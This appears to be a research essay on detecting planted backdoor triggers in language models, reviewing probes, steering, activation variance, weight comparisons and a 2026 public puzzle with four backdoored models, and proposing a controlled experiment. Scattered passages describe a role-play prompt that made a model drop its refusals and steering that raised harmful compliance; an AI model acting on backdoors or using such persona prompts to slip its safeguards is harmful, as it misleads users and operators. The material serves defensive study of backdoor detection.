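Unlike the variance score, functional attribution examines the mechanism behind the answer the model gave to a trigger-like prompt. If a fragment of a trigger disturbs the early MLP blocks but the model still produces its usual answer in the usual way, the correlation could be normal. A high variance score with normal attribution would suggest that the disturbance had little effect on the answer. This combination would be worth testing on near misses, which are already known to cause the disturbance without the behaviour.

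### Probes and the difference between detecting and steering

The oldest way to find a direction is to learn it from examples. A linear probe learns a direction w from two sets of activations and scores a new activation vector h by w·h. In 2024, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic used such probes on sleeper agents and found that a direction built from generic pairs of contrasting sentences could predict when a model was about to switch to its planted behaviour.

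Generic contrasts don't suit every backdoor. Zhong and Raghunathan tried the approach on one of the competition models, using one pair that contrasted cheerful words with curses and another that contrasted usual with unusual statements. The probes separated harmful requests from harmless ones but could not fully separate requests with the trigger from those without it. A probe responds to whatever distinguishes its examples, and the trigger makes the model comply with a harmful request, which isn't the same as the request being harmful. The main directions of variation learned from unlabelled prompts showed the trigger when 313 of the prompts contained it, but not when only 10 did.

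Once someone has a direction, it is tempting to test it by steering, which means adding the direction to the model's activations or removing it and watching the behaviour. But a direction can be good for detection and poor for steering, or the reverse. Zhong and Raghunathan's experiments on unlearning, in which fine-tuning makes a model appear to forget a subject, include both cases:

| Model | Prompts on the forgotten subject flagged | Effect of steering |
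|---|---|---|
| Llama-style model made to forget Harry Potter | 86% | Most resistant of the three |
| Zephyr made to forget hazardous biology and cyber knowledge | 34% | Recovered 77% of its biology performance and 39% of its cyber performance |
| Model trained to break off harmful replies | 89% | Harmful compliance rose from 10% to 82%, with help from a short prefix |

In the Harry Potter model, the directions detected the subject well but did little to restore the knowledge. In Zephyr, they missed two thirds of the relevant prompts, yet steering restored most of the biology performance. The MLP features that Antoun and colleagues found in Gaperon resemble the Harry Potter directions, since the features identified triggered prompts perfectly but had almost no influence on the switch to French.

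A direction may track the trigger without controlling the behaviour, so a failed steering test is only weak evidence against a detector. A successful test shows that artificially adding the direction can produce the behaviour, but not that a particular prompt activates it. The detector still has to be tested on held-out prompts with and without the trigger.

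## A public search for planted triggers, and the controls it shows to be necessary

In most of the experiments so far, the researchers already knew the trigger, which a real investigator wouldn't. In February 2026, the trading firm Jane Street released four models with planted backdoors as a public puzzle, without revealing the triggers. The puzzle drew about 100 entrants. No public write-up seems to report a test of the variance of MLP activations, but several entrants tried related measurements. Jane Street has since disclosed two of the four answers, so we can check some of those attempts.

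### The models and the answers

The warm-up model was a modified copy of Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, which runs on a single good graphics card. The other three were modified copies of DeepSeek-V3, each with 671 billion parameters and more than 600 gigabytes in size, so Jane Street provided an online interface that returned replies and, on request, activations. In *Frequently Asked Questions / General Support*, ricsonc explained on the firm's behalf that it capped each person's daily use. One entrant complained that activations took much longer to arrive than replies.

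Jane Street announced the winners on 12 May. The triggers and solver counts below come from two entrants who relayed the firm's update: tushard, and Kruger (2026) in *Solving the Jane Street Dormant LLM Challenge*. Entrants compared each model with its original to work out for themselves which weights Jane Street had changed.

| Model | Changed weights | Trigger | Planted behaviour | Solvers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
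| Warm-up (7B) | MLP: gate, up and down in all 28 layers | First 15 digits of pi | Spells out the golden ratio in English | About 15 |
| Model 1 (671B) | Attention | A Game of Life board drawn with "O" and "." | Works out the next board | 3 |
| Model 2 (671B) | Attention | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | 0 |
| Model 3 (671B) | Attention | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | 0 |

The Game of Life is a grid of live and dead cells. A live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are. *Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs*, by an astrophysicist who solved model 1, reports that model 1, given a board with the rows ".O.", "OOO" and "...", counted each cell's live neighbours and correctly drew the next board. Model 2 interpreted the same board as a drawing of a diamond. Model 1 did not continue the game when the words "Solve this:"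 came before the board, or when the board used X instead of O.

The warm-up model is the best case for an MLP monitor because its backdoor is in the matrices that the monitor would record. The large models kept their original MLP weights, so their MLP activations could react to a trigger only if the modified attention blocks changed the inputs to the MLP blocks.

Even the disclosed pi trigger rarely works on its own. In ricsonc's thread, an entrant tested the first 11 to 16 digits of pi under two system prompts. The golden ratio never appeared under greedy decoding and appeared in only 8 of about 1,200 sampled replies. Casual mentions of pi, or even of pie, worked better. The entrant suspects that changing only MLP weights can't teach a model to recognise an exact sequence of tokens, and that the model learned something closer to the concept of pi. The test is useful because it supplies a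 prompt that contains the official trigger but nearly always gets an ordinary reply, which is the case a variance monitor is meant for. Nobody seems to have published the activations.

### What entrants saw in the activations

Kruger's search started from early MLP layers. He used a technique called SipIt to find "hot tokens", those with unusually low cosine similarity between activations in layers 2 and 3, in the warm-up model. He then put these tokens into a prompt, and the model produced the phrase "The Dormant One". When he told model 3 "You are The Dormant One", it adopted a theatrical persona and complied with requests it had previously refused.

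He tested all three large models by asking for "I hate you" 100 times. Each refused by default and complied after the trigger he had proposed for it, so he submitted three solutions. All three were wrong, as was his trigger for the warm-up model, and he retracted them on the day of the announcement. He now attributes the compliance to role-play, since a model trained to follow instructions will adopt many personas and may drop its usual refusals when it does. Jane Street had seen many such false positives, and its list included jailbreak prompts and the greeting "hello claude", which makes DeepSeek models identify as Claude with or without a backdoor.

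The hot tokens may well have been real anomalies, but Kruger's submission doesn't report how they behaved in the original Qwen model, so they could have been rare or badly handled tokens that would stand out in either model. The phrase they led to should also have been suspect because it resembles "dormant-model", the puzzle's name for its models.

A post in the Hugging Face thread *Warmup task* describes a better test, apparently on a practice model with known triggers. The entrant scored individual tokens by "MLP divergence", probably a comparison with the base model. Two emoji triggers ranked in the top 0.3%. A trigger made of four nonsense words did not stand out. The tokenizer split it into 11 common fragments, whose average score was 0.91, compared with a median of 0.87 for all tokens.

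This is the closest result in the puzzle to a measured detection rate for MLP activations, and it is mixed. If the sweep covered Qwen's whole vocabulary of about 150,000 tokens, the top 0.3% contains about 450 candidates, few enough to test. The sweep's failure on the passphrase is expected, because it scored tokens in isolation and the fragments only become a trigger in combination. A monitor that scores whole prompts might do better. The entrant found no outlying token in Jane Street's warm-up model and correctly concluded that its trigger was longer than one token.

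The astrophysicist came closest to measuring variance in the large models, by plotting the lengths of activation vectors for prompts that looked odd and prompts that didn't, but nothing stood out. Variance is mostly squared length, so this is slight evidence against the score. However, the comparison was made by eye, and one person judged which prompts looked odd. There is no sign that any of the prompts contained a trigger.

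*Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models* describes how two friends tried the kind of probe that Anthropic had used on sleeper agents. The probe's AUROC was about the same for harmless strings of unusual text as for the triggers they believed were real. They suggest that backdoors of this kind don't give the model a general "defecting" state that such a probe could detect. It is at least as likely that the probe was responding to unusual text.

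tushard had a related problem, described in the original submission, which tushardahiya, in *What i found in my attempt in solving the challenge*, posted on Hugging Face. In several cases, adding *any* extra context to a prompt shifted the early activations, so the submission relied mainly on comparisons of replies.

One activation measurement did support the Game of Life answer for model 1. Once the astrophysicist had a candidate trigger, they measured how far the activations moved along directions taken from the change in weights. The same technique did not work well on the warm-up model.

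### Weights and output probabilities did better

Several entrants exposed the warm-up model's planted reply without guessing a trigger. They exaggerated the difference between its weights and the original's:

W(α) = W_original + α(W_suspect − W_original)

At α = 1, this is Jane Street's model. The astrophysicist found that it consistently recited the golden ratio at around α = 5 and produced gibberish at α = 10. *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models* reports the same recitation from an empty chat template. The golden ratio suggested trying other mathematical constants, and a few prompts about pi were enough to find the trigger.

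The pair then found the golden ratio a second way, using only output probabilities. They built up replies one token at a time, favouring tokens that the suspect model considered much likelier than the original did. In its simplest form, the score for a token is

log p_suspect − log p_original

A token with a probability of 2% in the suspect model and 0.1% in the original scores log 20, or about 3.0. A token with probabilities of 60% and 50% scores only 0.18, although it is much more likely to appear. After about 100 tokens, several of the highest-scoring replies contained the golden ratio. So in the one model with modified MLP blocks, anyone with access to the output probabilities and the original model could find the planted reply without recording activations.

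Once the pair had the reply, they used an automated search that swaps tokens in a prompt to make a chosen reply more likely. The best single token, "PI", did not set off the behaviour, but a two-token string containing "pi" did, so testing only single tokens would have missed it.

For model 1, the astrophysicist broke the weight changes into their main directions and listed the tokens closest to each. Tokens containing "O" or ".O" were prominent in layers 3, 4 and 5. The astrophysicist gave the list to Gemini, Google's chatbot, which suggested the Game of Life after a few rounds of prompts. According to Kruger, Jane Street confirmed that this was one of the three winning approaches.

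Comparing weights requires the original model, though, and listing tokens this way worked poorly on the warm-up model. Nobody solved models 2 or 3 by any method. The pair also adapted Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner, starting from the tokens on which the warm-up model's predictions differed most from the original's, but none of the resulting candidates produced anything interesting.

### Why the failures are weak evidence

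The puzzle was a limited test of activation monitoring. Entrants worked in their spare time with an interface that limited how many activations they could collect. tushard's most promising prompts for model 3 often stalled before the model processed a token. Only a handful of the roughly 100 entrants published detailed accounts, and these include few sample sizes or error rates.

Hardly anyone ran the true trigger through an activation score, and an investigator can't estimate how often a detector misses triggers without testing it on some. If none of the odd-looking prompts contained a trigger, ordinary scores were correct for all of them. The large models are also a hard test for an MLP monitor because their planted changes were all in attention blocks.

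The false positives are more informative, because they don't depend on having the true trigger. Several careful people found repeatable effects, checked them and were still wrong. Their errors suggest what a proper test of the variance score must control for.

### Controls that would have caught the errors

#### Fake triggers

The probe result shows why a suspected trigger must be compared with equally strange strings. Each comparison string should have the same number of tokens as the suspected trigger, with tokens about as rare, and should appear at the same point in the prompt. Even if the suspected trigger is not a real one, it has a one-in-ten chance of ranking first in a group of ten such strings.

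#### Near misses

tushard changed one detail at a time, which ruled out several early ideas. With the system prompt "Current year: 2025.", model 1 wrote a login function that compared plaintext passwords, whereas by default it used hashed ones. Removing the colon restored the hashed version, and so did changing the year to 2026.

This boundary was unrelated to the disclosed trigger, though it is sharp enough to look deliberate. "Hello." had the same effect as the year 2025. Similarly, Kruger found that "Current date: October 2025" made model 1 comply with his "I hate you" request, while six other months and three other years did not. When a model is almost equally likely to give either of two replies, a trivial edit can change which one it gives. Near misses can therefore show which detail an effect depends on, but not that somebody planted it.

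#### The original model, and a harmlessly trained one

Running the same prompts through the original DeepSeek-V3 would probably have exposed the role-play problem. Kruger discounted malicious code as evidence because he knew the original also wrote it on request, but he reported no such check for "I hate you", his main evidence.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, give a more general reason for this control. They trained sparse autoencoders on language models with random weights, which have learned nothing. In many settings, the usual quality measures and automatic explanations could not distinguish these autoencoders from ones trained on real models. A convincing pattern in a suspect model is therefore weak evidence until someone has checked for it in a model that shouldn't have it.

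The original model is not a sufficient control, however. *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models* proposed long strings of mixed symbols as triggers for all three large models. Its search could not find reliable triggers for the same replies in the original DeepSeek-V3, or when the replies were swapped between the suspect models. These checks were sensible, but the proposed answer for model 1, endless repetition of "ODE", is unrelated to the Game of Life.

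A comparison with the original also picks up side effects of fine-tuning, such as the ones Minder and colleagues found on unrelated text. A better control is a copy with the same amount of fine-tuning on similar data but no backdoor. In *Backdoor Challenge Announcement*, ArianVR describes a later contest with seven small models, including one with an undeclared trigger and five decoys. ArianVR claims that several public scanners rated a clean model as more suspicious than the backdoored one, which would also show the need for such a control. The claim comes from the organiser's own advertisement for the contest and needs independent confirmation.

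#### Layers chosen in advance

DeepSeek-V3 has 61 layers, and Jane Street changed up to three attention matrices in each. Anyone who reads through that many lists of tokens will find some that seem to share a theme. In model 1, two themes looked coherent, but only one was relevant. The pair found clean energy and climate in layers 36 to 59, and the astrophysicist found the Game of Life symbols in layers 3 to 5.

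Kruger's results for model 1 included the right symbols, but he dismissed them as common tokens and pursued "October" instead. He wrote afterwards, "The signal was in the data I filtered out." To avoid both mistakes, an investigator should fix the layers, the vectors and the rules for discarding results before looking at any suspected trigger. A variance monitor involves just as many choices, since it can combine any layer with any projection and any way of summarising the tokens.

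#### Ordinary prompts from several domains

If any added context shifts early activations, as tushardahiya found, a baseline of short chat questions will make every longer prompt look suspicious. The held-out ordinary prompts should include code, mathematics, other languages and conversations with a system prompt, and the false-positive rate should be low in each domain. Mathematics is essential for the warm-up model because a detector might otherwise flag the digits of pi just for being digits.

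### Two cheaper rivals

A variance score also has to outperform simpler measurements. The most obvious is *perplexity*, which measures how surprising a model finds a text. If p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities the model gave to the n tokens before seeing each one, then

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

For four tokens with probabilities of 0.5, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.01, the product is 0.0001 and the perplexity is 10. The model was as uncertain, on average, as if it had been choosing among ten equally likely tokens. If the last token is instead a stray symbol with a probability of one in a million, the perplexity rises to 100.

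Perplexity would flag many nonsense triggers, and it doesn't require access to activations. If variance flags only the same prompts, it detects strange text no better than perplexity does and needs more access to the model. But perplexity would probably miss the warm-up trigger, because the digits of pi are so common in training data that most language models can predict each digit from the last few. A high variance score on a prompt with low perplexity would therefore be much more interesting than one on gibberish.

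The other rival is the probability distribution of the model's next token. Without a reference model, an investigator can measure its entropy. With one, they can measure the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the suspect's probabilities p with the original's probabilities q:

KL = Σ p log(p / q)

Suppose only two replies are possible, and the original model gives the first a probability of 88% while the suspect model gives it 60%. The KL divergence is 0.6 × log(0.60/0.88) + 0.4 × log(0.40/0.12), or about 0.25, even though both models choose the same reply under greedy decoding. The divergence is zero when the probabilities match exactly, so activation variance could add information in that case. It could also help when the investigator has no original model.

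### An experiment that combines the controls

Nobody appears to have run an experiment with all of these controls, but one is within reach of a small research group. It could go like this:

1. Write ten nonsense strings of eight tokens each, matched for the rarity of their tokens and for their perplexity under the original Qwen2.5 7B Instruct.
2. Fine-tune ten backdoored copies of that model. Each gets a different string as its trigger, assigned by lot, and nine tenths of the training data is ordinary conversation.
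3. Fine-tune ten harmless copies on the same data, except that the string now comes with an ordinary reply.
4. Collect ordinary prompts from chat, code, mathematics, Japanese text and conversations with a system prompt. Use half to compute the baseline and half to set the threshold.
5. Write 500 questions with short answers. Add the first four tokens of each string to every question, and run all the versions through all 21 models.
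6. For each model, keep only the questions for which none of the ten fragments changes a word of the greedy reply.
7. Score the remaining prompts by the variance of the up output in layers 0 to 8, taking the token furthest from the baseline in either direction and excluding the first token and the template. Compute perplexity, entropy and KL divergence for the same prompts.

The fragments serve as the near misses. A full trigger should change the reply, so the researchers would use it only to check that each backdoor works. Each model's trigger is a fake trigger in the other nine, so an intrinsically strange string has no advantage. Step 6 removes any fragment that sets off the behaviour and, to keep the comparison fair, removes the same questions for all ten fragments. If very few questions remain, the researchers need shorter answers.

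For each model, the researchers average the variance score for each fragment and rank the ten fragments. By chance, a model's own fragment would rank first in about one model out of ten. If the models' results are independent, the probability of this happening in four or more of the ten is only about 1%. The first condition for success is therefore that the right fragment ranks first in at least four of the ten backdoored models, and clearly less often in the harmless copies. If it ranks first equally often in both, the score is detecting strings the model saw in training, whether or not the model has a backdoor.

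Variance also has to find fragments that perplexity, entropy and KL divergence don't rank first, or it adds nothing for an investigator who can compute all of them. To be usable as an alarm, it should flag at least half of the prompts containing the right fragment, at a threshold that flags no more than 1% of ordinary prompts in any domain and no more than 5% of prompts with the other nine fragments. The 1% and 5% limits are judgements about what an operator could tolerate, and a team could reasonably choose others if it did so before seeing the results.

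Researchers can then compute the same score, with the same layers and settings, on Jane Street's warm-up model and the original Qwen. They would test the first 15 digits of pi and, as fake triggers, the first 15 digits of *e* and of the square root of 2, which the model can probably predict about as easily. The astrophysicist found that *e* sometimes set off the behaviour too, so it may be a near miss. Somebody with one graphics card could run this part in an afternoon. If the variance for pi doesn't stand out in a model whose backdoor was written into its MLP weights, that would be much stronger evidence against the method than anything the entrants reported.
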